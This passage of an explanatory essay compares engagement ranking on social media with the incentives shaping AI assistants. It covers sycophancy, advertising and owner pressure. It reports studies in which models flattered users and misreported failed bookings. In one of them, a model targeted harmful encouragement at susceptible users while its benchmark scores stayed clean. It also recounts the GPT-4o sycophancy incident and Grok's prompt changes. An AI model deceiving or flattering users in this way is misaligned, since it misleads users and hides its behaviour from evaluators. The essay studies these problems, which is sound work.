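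Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, with 0.3 for strangers. If everyone arguing under the political post is a stranger and the friend's photo counts in full, the insult's score falls to 0.44 and the photo ranks first again. The formula could therefore bring friends together or promote quarrels, depending on who was commenting on what.

### Facebook's change of 2018

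Facebook had a business problem as well as a stated social purpose. Likes, comments and reshares fell throughout 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). A team worked out the new points in just over a month, using surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries and experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments. When Facebook announced the change in January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

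The change met Facebook's business needs. Comments fell more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved in tests. The internal documents conflict on whether people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz say they did, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, the change increased the time people spent looking at the feed.

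Publishers and politicians soon adapted. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and other publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party had, by its own estimate, increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

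Facebook's data scientists put much of the blame on reshares. The software boosted posts that it predicted would draw comments or more shares from people further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this boost for posts about health and civic matters, after tests suggested that doing so reduced false content. Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if it would noticeably reduce interactions, according to a memo by the employee who briefed him.

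Some of these witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to avoid responsibility for it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this came in the 15 months after violent clashes over Catalan independence, which may have contributed to it.

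The "angry" button has probably received too much of the blame. From 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* presents this as a boost for provocative posts. But the Cato Institute points out that "love" earned the same five points and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The reports from political parties are more convincing. Parties in several countries told Facebook much the same thing, and some said they had changed their policy positions to suit the feed.

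### Angrier posts, and not what people asked for

To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to separate it from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all of them in random order.

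The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile towards the writer's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their own political opponents than after reading the chronological ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

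Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall they slightly preferred the tweets Twitter selected, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so ranking was apparently holding their attention with political tweets they would rather not have seen.

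Asking people what they want has a drawback too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each person had said they wanted. It was less angry and less hostile, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Tweets hostile to the other side were as common as before. A company that switched from clicks to surveys could therefore end up with a calmer feed that showed people less disagreement.

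The audit recorded how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, which may not last, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A longer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders write their own ranking software, supports the audit's findings. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

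### Why switching the ranking off did so little

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics and Meta employees ran during the 2020 presidential election, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People whose feeds were switched from ranked to chronological order spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. On both platforms they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking had been keeping some unreliable material out of view.

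After three months, participants' issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge had not changed significantly. A companion experiment, described in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds. Attitudes again stayed the same, but people knew less about the news. Facebook's data scientists had been right that reshares spread misinformation, but removing them also removed news from trustworthy sources, which accounted for more of the reshared material than untrustworthy ones did.

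In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching ranking on shifted opinions but switching it off did not, which suggests why a test like Meta's could miss an effect of ranking. X let users choose their feed in the summer of 2023, and about a quarter of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers then assigned feeds at random for seven weeks.

Among people who started with the chronological feed, turning on the ranking shifted an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents.

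Switching the ranking off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lack of data can't explain this, because about three times as many participants had started on the ranked feed as on the unranked one. Affective polarization didn't change in either direction.

Part of the explanation is that some people began to follow conservative activists. X's ranking showed users more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. Among those whose accounts the researchers could check, 11.7% of people newly given the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching back to chronological order would not have restored people's old feeds. The researchers calculated that, after seven weeks, a chronological feed would have shown people who had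 used the ranking 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown those who had not.

This can only be part of the explanation, since few people changed whom they followed. The two groups also differed from the start. The ranked feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The contrast remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these characteristics, but people who choose to control their own feed may differ in ways the surveys didn't record. The experiment also didn't put anyone on the ranked feed and then take them off it, so the claim that the shift in opinion would persist is an inference from the accounts people followed and from the users who had the ranking switched off.

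If the inference is right, the result of an experiment depends heavily on when it is run. Suppose ranking moves a new user's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, with an invented split of 0.10 through accounts she starts to follow and 0.02 through posts the software inserts. Years later, researchers give a random half of such users a chronological feed. Both halves still follow the accounts they found through ranking, so the 0.10 cancels out. The experiment can detect only the remaining 0.02, which would take about 78,000 people in a simple comparison of two equal groups. The researchers would probably report no effect, which would be right about switching ranking off that year but would not show that ranking had never changed anyone's opinions.

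A test run years after ranking was introduced also doesn't measure how ranking changed the posts themselves. Users with a chronological feed in 2020 were reading posts by publishers and parties that had spent years learning what spread on the ranked feed. If a Polish party posts mostly attacks, its followers see mostly attacks from it in either feed. Milli and colleagues say their audit may also understate the long-run effect of ranking for this reason.

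Researchers could avoid the first problem by assigning people a feed on the day they join a platform. They would have to compare whole countries or networks with different ranking rules to deal with the second. Without such studies, the null result from Meta is compatible with a lasting early effect or with no effect. The result from X doesn't show which is true of Facebook, because the effect on X depends on what the platform promoted in 2023, under an owner with strong political views. However, Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, according to an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite.

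### How much of the early error ranking explains

The change in ranking undermines Benkler's forecast most directly, because it depended on readers choosing what to link to. Readers of a ranked feed still filtered it, in a sense, but through their reactions rather than their judgments. The audit of Twitter found that the two differ on politics. Benkler could not have observed this in 2006, though the anonymous respondent who expected hidden filtering in 2004 anticipated the change better.

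Ranking explains much of what people saw on social media, but there is weaker evidence that it changed how they felt about each other, which matters for the forecasts about tolerance and trust. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the largest test of alternatives, used a browser extension to reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Across 9,386 people, five alternative rankings taken together narrowed the gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge. The gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, or nine degrees between 2009 and 2024, so the alternatives reversed about a sixth of that growth.

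A sixth is a rough estimate that could be too low or too high. The full effect of ranking may be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't undo old habits of following or change what politicians wrote. It may also be smaller, because the researchers replaced engagement-based ranking with something designed to reduce hostility, and Meta's plain chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization. As a Facebook spokesman said of divisions in general when the internal documents came out, American affective polarization was growing decades before News Feed existed, so ranking can't have started it, though it may have added to it.

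The effect on accuracy is even harder to estimate. Meta's experiment found no change in political knowledge. But the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which one alternative ranking led to more accurate factual judgments than engagement-based ranking. Ranking can evidently affect accuracy, but nobody has shown that it made the public as a whole less accurate.

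On this evidence, ranking was probably a substantial part of why early predictions were wrong about what public debate online would be like, and a smaller part of why they were wrong about what people would come to think of one another. Dan Williams's explanation, that open access gave people what they already wanted, could still account for much of the error.

Ranking also does little to excuse the optimists of 2010, because its purpose had already been reported. In October 2009, eWeek wrote that Facebook chose popular stories to boost engagement, so that people would spend more time on the site and see more advertising. The experts who answered that winter's survey, which asked them about Google and intelligence, could have known how Facebook was changing and why.

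## Will AI assistants change as social media did?

A company can change an AI assistant faster than Facebook changed its feed. It can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt (hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation), or add software that picks among several draft replies. Users will still see the same name and screen. The experiments on persuasion, flattery and conspiracy theories all used versions that developers had trained with particular goals, so their results are a guide to later versions only if the goals stay similar. Those goals could change if a company started to reward engagement, or if an owner or government used its control of an assistant to favour its own views.

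### How approval turns into agreement

The people who rate an assistant's replies tend to like being agreed with, and training can turn that mild preference into a much stronger habit. In the standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trained model gives reply y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the reply's probability before this training, r(y) is the reward model's score, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies start out equally likely and differ only in that one agrees with the user. People prefer the agreeable reply 52% of the time. A typical reward model turns that into a score gap of ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. If β is 0.05, the trained model gives the agreeable reply 83% of the time, and if β is 0.02, it does so 98% of the time. People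 who barely cared have produced a model that nearly always agrees.

Developers can also reward accuracy, so the outcome depends on the weights they choose, as it does with a ranked feed. Training on approval may also not be the only cause of sycophancy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that some of it may come from the text that models first learn from, and that the size of each contribution is unclear.

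It matters whether a model is trained on ratings from paid raters or from its users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. When users do the rating, the model can use what they wrote in the conversation to learn what pleases people like them.

### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these bots more engaging without retraining them. The company trained a second, smaller model on the app's own conversations to predict how users would react to a message. The chatbot then drafted four replies, and the app showed the one predicted to get the best reaction,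 applying engagement-based ranking to draft replies instead of posts.

In a thirty-day test, Chai gave separate groups of new users the plain chatbot or one of three selecting models:

| What the selecting model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
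| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

With more training data, the gain in conversation length reached about 51%. (The figure in the paper's abstract is "up to 70%", but the largest gain in its results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot.) Of the three selecting models, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back a month later. A company can therefore give up one kind of engagement and still pursue another.

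The bots were meant to entertain, and Irvine and colleagues didn't examine whether the chosen replies were more flattering or less true. Some of the gain may have come from better writing. The experiment does show that a company can change an assistant's behaviour considerably with a cheap addition that users can't see.

Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns when it is trained directly on users' approval. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3, which already had safety training. Other language models simulated users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team retrained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

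When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to steal or take drugs. It told travellers that failed bookings had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

The team then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

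Two fixes partly backfired. The team added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

This study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Real users don't come with a written description of their character, although the result held when the team stopped describing the susceptible users as gullible. The models were also small by today's standards. Still, most trials in this field would miss the kind of harm found in this experiment. If an assistant shifted the beliefs of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

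### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, to which OpenAI had made five major updates in a year. In each update, OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, memory made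 the sycophancy worse.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and their instructions didn't mention sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it, but the launch process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than a few testers' unease and released the update.

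The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement from Tuesday in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

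The New York Times reported in November 2025 that engagement was also a factor. It said that people who tried this version before launch were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too flattering.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to be willing to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user numbers look good, and to announce small changes as well as large ones. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. So the users had changed as well as the product, and OpenAI had not updated its tests enough to reflect this.

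ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, when an update made it more flattering. A company can therefore drift towards flattery just by trying to please its customers, and relying on subscriptions instead of advertising does not rule this out. But OpenAI reversed the change within five days, while Facebook took two years to remove even part of the boost that its 2018 formula gave to reshared posts. OpenAI probably acted quickly partly because the change was so sudden. If it had made ChatGPT equally flattering in twenty small steps, each version would have differed much less from the last, and fewer users might have complained.

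### Sycophancy since then

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, released in August 2025, includes a test with prompts designed to draw out flattery. GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time and the main GPT-5 model 5.2%. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy had fallen by 69% with free users and 75% with paying ones. Many customers disliked the new model, which they found cold. Within days OpenAI let paying users go back to GPT-4o, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer, a change it said had not increased sycophancy.

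Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest Claude models were 70% to 85% less sycophantic on its automated tests than one released four months earlier. In a harder test, new models had to continue real conversations in which an older Claude had already been too agreeable. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of them, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, did so in 37%. Anthropic suggested there may be a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

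In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 did far better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together with the results above, this suggests that flattery has become rarer in short exchanges but is still a problem in long conversations, and that companies differ considerably. OpenAI made its model less flattering when many of its customers wanted the flattery back, which we wouldn't expect if companies cared only about engagement.

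### How far advertising has gone

William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study management and psychology at Northwestern University, expect advertising to undo this progress. They argued in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (June 2026), much as Schneier and Sanders had, that a company funding its assistant with adverts would have the same reason as Facebook to keep people coming back, and that "what keeps people coming back is rarely what challenges them".

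Advertising in ChatGPT has grown very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Revenue, as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | OpenAI announces a test in the United States | None |
| February | Adverts appear for users of the free version | Not given |
| Within six weeks | More than 600 advertisers | Over $100 million |
| 31 August | Tens of thousands of advertisers | $1 billion |
| 21 October | Over 100,000 advertisers so far, in 89 countries | Not given |
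| Early December | After the Cyber Monday sales | $3 billion |

The early figures come from Brady and Finkel. The summer and autumn figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the annualized run rate was $2 billion before the holiday season, so the December figure may be a seasonal peak.

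Rivals differ in how far they have moved towards advertising. Google has told advertisers that it plans to put adverts in Gemini in 2026, according to Brady and Finkel. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind job listing that points to adverts based on users' conversations. Meta uses what people tell its assistant to target adverts on its other services, so it can profit from the assistant without putting adverts in it. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that companies would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of adverts, arguing that even adverts that didn't affect Claude's answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return.

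OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that adverts would not influence answers. The promise responded to reports in December 2025, noted by PPC Land, that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content. Labelled adverts appear below an answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model reads several turns of the conversation to work out what the person wants. That model is separate from the system that writes the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). When a reporter put 500 questions to the free version for Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, about one new conversation in five produced an advert. In March OpenAI said that adverts had not affected its measures of users' trust.

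Brady and Finkel think that separating adverts from answers does not address the danger, which lies in what the company will want from the product as a whole. They are right that adverts change the company's incentive. A subscriber pays the same whether she sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses, so it wants her to renew but has no direct reason to keep her talking. A free user who sees adverts brings in more money when she starts more conversations that advertisers will pay for.

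The effect of advertising on political beliefs depends heavily on which conversations it gives a company reason to prolong. Facebook puts adverts between posts, so an hour of arguing about immigration can carry as many adverts as an hour of looking at holiday photos. OpenAI's rules for the January test kept adverts away from politics, health and other sensitive subjects. In most of its campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or for results such as sales, so someone choosing a mattress is worth far more to OpenAI than someone angry about an election. If the rules last, OpenAI has little direct reason to prolong political conversations. It still has an indirect reason, because a person who enjoys hearing that she is right about politics may come back later to shop.

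### What the companies say they optimize

OpenAI wrote in its January principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This doesn't cover return visits or users' approval, which Chai's results show can diverge widely from time spent. OpenAI says that when it tests new models, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and "usage patterns".

According to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff in October 2025 that the company faced exceptional competition and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. On 2 December OpenAI issued the "code red" that PPC Land describes, which put the company's resources into improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that chief executive Sam Altman called in his memo for "better use of user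 signals", the same kind of data that had helped cause the trouble in April.

An internal OpenAI strategy document, disclosed in the US government's antitrust case against Google, describes a plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that knows its users and helps them with almost any task. Meta documents that Business Insider obtained in July 2025 described chatbots that would message people first, to bring them back.

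This evidence shows that OpenAI had a target for usage and was looking again at a method of reaching it that can reward flattery. Facebook was in a similar position before it changed its formula in 2018. The evidence doesn't prove that any of the large companies trains its main model to prolong conversations, since every business wants more customers and a better product attracts them too.

### What restrains the companies

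OpenAI depends on adverts much less than Facebook did. It projects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so even at the December rate of $3 billion a year, adverts would provide less than 9% of the total. In 2018 adverts provided more than 98% of Facebook's revenue. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists OpenAI's other sources of revenue as subscriptions, shopping and fees from businesses that build on its models.

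This comparison will probably become less reassuring. Over a year, $3 billion comes to $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users, while Facebook earned about $25 per user in 2018. WPP Media forecasts that adverts in generative AI will bring in $100 billion a year by 2030, much of it for OpenAI and Google (Axios, 2026). In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) says he thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat those companies' history, though he doesn't think it is simply doing so. OpenAI also needs the money, since it expects $115 billion in capital spending by 2029. It has left open whether it will extend adverts to more of its paid plans.

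The average for the company also combines two groups of customers. Businesses and subscribers pay for the product they use, but most of the public uses the free version, which has to make money from adverts or by persuading people to upgrade. Even if business customers demand accuracy and everyone gets the same model, as optimists argue, a company could still give free users more pleasing answers. Chai's method shows how: for those users, the company could add a different system prompt, or a second model that picks the most pleasing of several accurate-sounding drafts. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but it would be possible even if Hanania is right that nobody can build a good reasoner with bad politics.

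Competition discourages only the faults that customers notice and dislike. An assistant that invented court cases would probably lose customers. But in April 2025, the users who tried the flattering version liked it, and in August many of them objected when it disappeared. A rival that offered more flattery might have gained customers. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an extremely sycophantic chatbot less, which suggests that the appeal of flattery has a limit, but that limit may be some way above the level that is best for accuracy.

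Lawsuits have given companies a stronger reason to act. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and claimed that GPT-4o's design had encouraged him to depend on it. Google and the companion app Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar cases brought by several families. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". These pressures work best when a particular person is severely harmed, and nobody can sue because an assistant made a million people slightly too sure of their opinions.

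Regulators have mostly focused on the same severe harms. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who mention suicide, and to remind children to take breaks. An earlier draft would also have banned techniques that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed the ban. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the problem that if a company trains a model to earn advertising revenue, users can't tell whether its answers put accuracy first. Rules on where adverts appear wouldn't solve this.

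### When the owner disagrees with the assistant

Grok provides the best evidence of an owner trying to change what an assistant tells people, because Musk often complains in public about its answers and then promises to fix them.

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often raised, in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

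In early July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Its published prompt now included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised a few days later. It blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. One of these was to reply like a human and "keep it engaging", which xAI said led Grok to echo extremist posts in the conversations it joined. So in this case the attempt to make an assistant engaging did political damage directly, without advertising being involved.

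The New York Times measured the effect of the changes more systematically in September 2025. Its reporters asked versions of Grok with prompts from different dates 41 political questions written by the polling organisation NORC. Between May and 11 July, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They moved to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. In one case, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Musk called the answer idiotic. The next day, Grok named low birth rates, which Musk often warns about.

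A few sentences in a prompt can therefore change an assistant's specific answers within a day, but their effect on its overall politics is much less predictable. Grok still contradicted many of Musk's followers in January 2026, although by March it leaned centre-right in Burn-Murdoch's simulation.

### Can an owner change a model's politics and keep it accurate?

Some research supports Hanania's view that this is difficult. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. The models also came to score left-leaning political statements higher, and this lean was stronger in larger models. The lean varied by topic, and it might reflect the examples of truth that the team used. But if accuracy and political slant are linked in a model, an owner who tries to change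 one may also change the other.

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or hateful answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. An owner who trains a model to be dishonest about one subject risks making it worse in general, which customers would notice.

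The evidence on the other side comes from undoing censorship. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was excellent at reasoning, avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or answered them with the government's line. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained it on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. The new version answered the questions, and Perplexity found that its scores on mathematics and reasoning hadn't changed. An owner could presumably also add censorship to a model without harming its reasoning.

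The two bodies of evidence are reasonably consistent if the difficulty depends on how much an owner tries to change. Making a model stay silent or give a fixed answer on a few hundred topics seems to have almost no drawbacks for the owner. Giving it a whole worldview that conflicts with much of its training text is harder, and xAI's experience suggests that the side effects can be embarrassing. But an owner who wants to influence public opinion may care about only a few hundred topics.

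### Twitter's change of owner

Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. Within about a month the company had laid off half its staff, stopped enforcing its rules against misinformation on Covid-19 and begun to restore suspended accounts, including Trump's. Platformer reported that in February 2023, after a post by Musk about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden, engineers multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by a thousand. Daniel Hickey and colleagues (*PLOS ONE*, 2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech on the site was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than in the months before. Someone who understood Twitter's software and users perfectly in 2021 could not have predicted these changes from that knowledge.

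In one way, an owner has less freedom with an assistant than with a social network. Musk could change what people saw on Twitter by promoting some existing posts over others, whereas an assistant has to write the new message itself, and may write it badly or contradict it the next day. But outsiders could see which accounts had returned to Twitter, while a slant in an assistant's private replies is much harder to spot because each person sees only a few of them.

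### Pressure from governments

Chinese law controls what AI assistants tell the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies must keep at least 500 test questions that their models should refuse to answer, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. The models must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that they should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

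The American government has used its power as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it excludes. The order doesn't apply to what companies offer the public, but maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, so companies could apply the same requirements to their public models. The requirements sound uncontroversial, but officials decide what counts as neutral, and a later administration could decide differently.

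Some officials have objected to particular answers. That same month Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on dealing with antisemitism. He suggested that this might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records. American courts would probably protect the companies from punishment for a chatbot's opinion. But a company that wants government contracts may still prefer to avoid a dispute by making its assistant vaguer about presidents, and users would not know why the answers had changed.

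### How to tell that an assistant is changing

Some warning signs would be public, such as OpenAI dropping or rewording its promise about time spent, allowing adverts next to conversations about politics or health, or placing adverts inside answers. OpenAI has already said it will look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could mean anything from a shopping button to a sponsored reply. Other signs would be a company announcing that it has given user feedback more weight in training, or releasing features meant mainly to bring people back.

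Other changes would show up only in tests that someone repeats. Researchers could put the same factual questions to each major assistant every month, half the time as a user who believes a claim and half the time as one who doubts it. The sycophancy gap is then

S = P(assistant endorses the claim | user believes it) − P(assistant endorses the claim | user doubts it).

Researchers need to track accuracy as well as the gap, because an assistant that ignores the user's opinion has a gap of zero even if its answers are wrong. If the gap grows while accuracy on neutral questions stays the same, the company is probably rewarding the assistant more for users' approval. If the gap stays the same but answers on a few subjects move together towards the views of the owner or the government, someone is probably steering those answers. The test should use both free and paid accounts, since a difference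 between them would suggest that adverts are affecting the assistant. It should also include long conversations and simulated users who seem dependent or easily led, because Williams and colleagues found that a model can behave badly with such users while behaving well with everyone else.

Companies can also remove faults, which weakens many pessimistic forecasts. Much of the evidence on delusional conversations, and on AI that promotes conspiracy theories, comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. Forecasts of harm based on those results therefore need evidence that later models have the same faults.

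The evidence for optimism is also dated, but debunking still worked when Costello and colleagues used a newer model in their trials. Whether the free version of ChatGPT will correct people without a researcher's instructions depends on what OpenAI rewards.

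## What happens when most people use the same few assistants

Mass use of assistants can change what newspapers print and what friends repeat, even for people who don't use an assistant. A forecast could therefore fail even if companies never changed their assistants and trials measured the effect on each user perfectly.

### What a control group leaves out

Let Y(1, a) be how accurate a user's beliefs are when a share a of the population uses an assistant, and Y(0, a) how accurate they would be if she alone gave it up. The full effect on her, compared with a world without assistants, is

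Y(1, a) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, a) − Y(0, a)] + [Y(0, a) − Y(0, 0)].

An ordinary trial estimates the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect on non-users, which the trial can't detect because this effect reaches the treatment and control groups alike.

Social media affected non-users partly because politicians and publishers adapted to it. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues analysed 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% in the decade after 2009. Members whose rude tweets drew more likes and retweets tended to post more of them later, though politics outside Twitter was probably getting nastier too. Reporters quoted politicians' tweets, so people who weren't on Twitter read the insults as well. In 2017 MTV News, Mic and other American outlets dismissed writers to make more video, which Facebook was promoting. This left their readers with fewer articles,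 whether or not they used Facebook. The deactivation experiments couldn't undo these changes for the people they took off Facebook.

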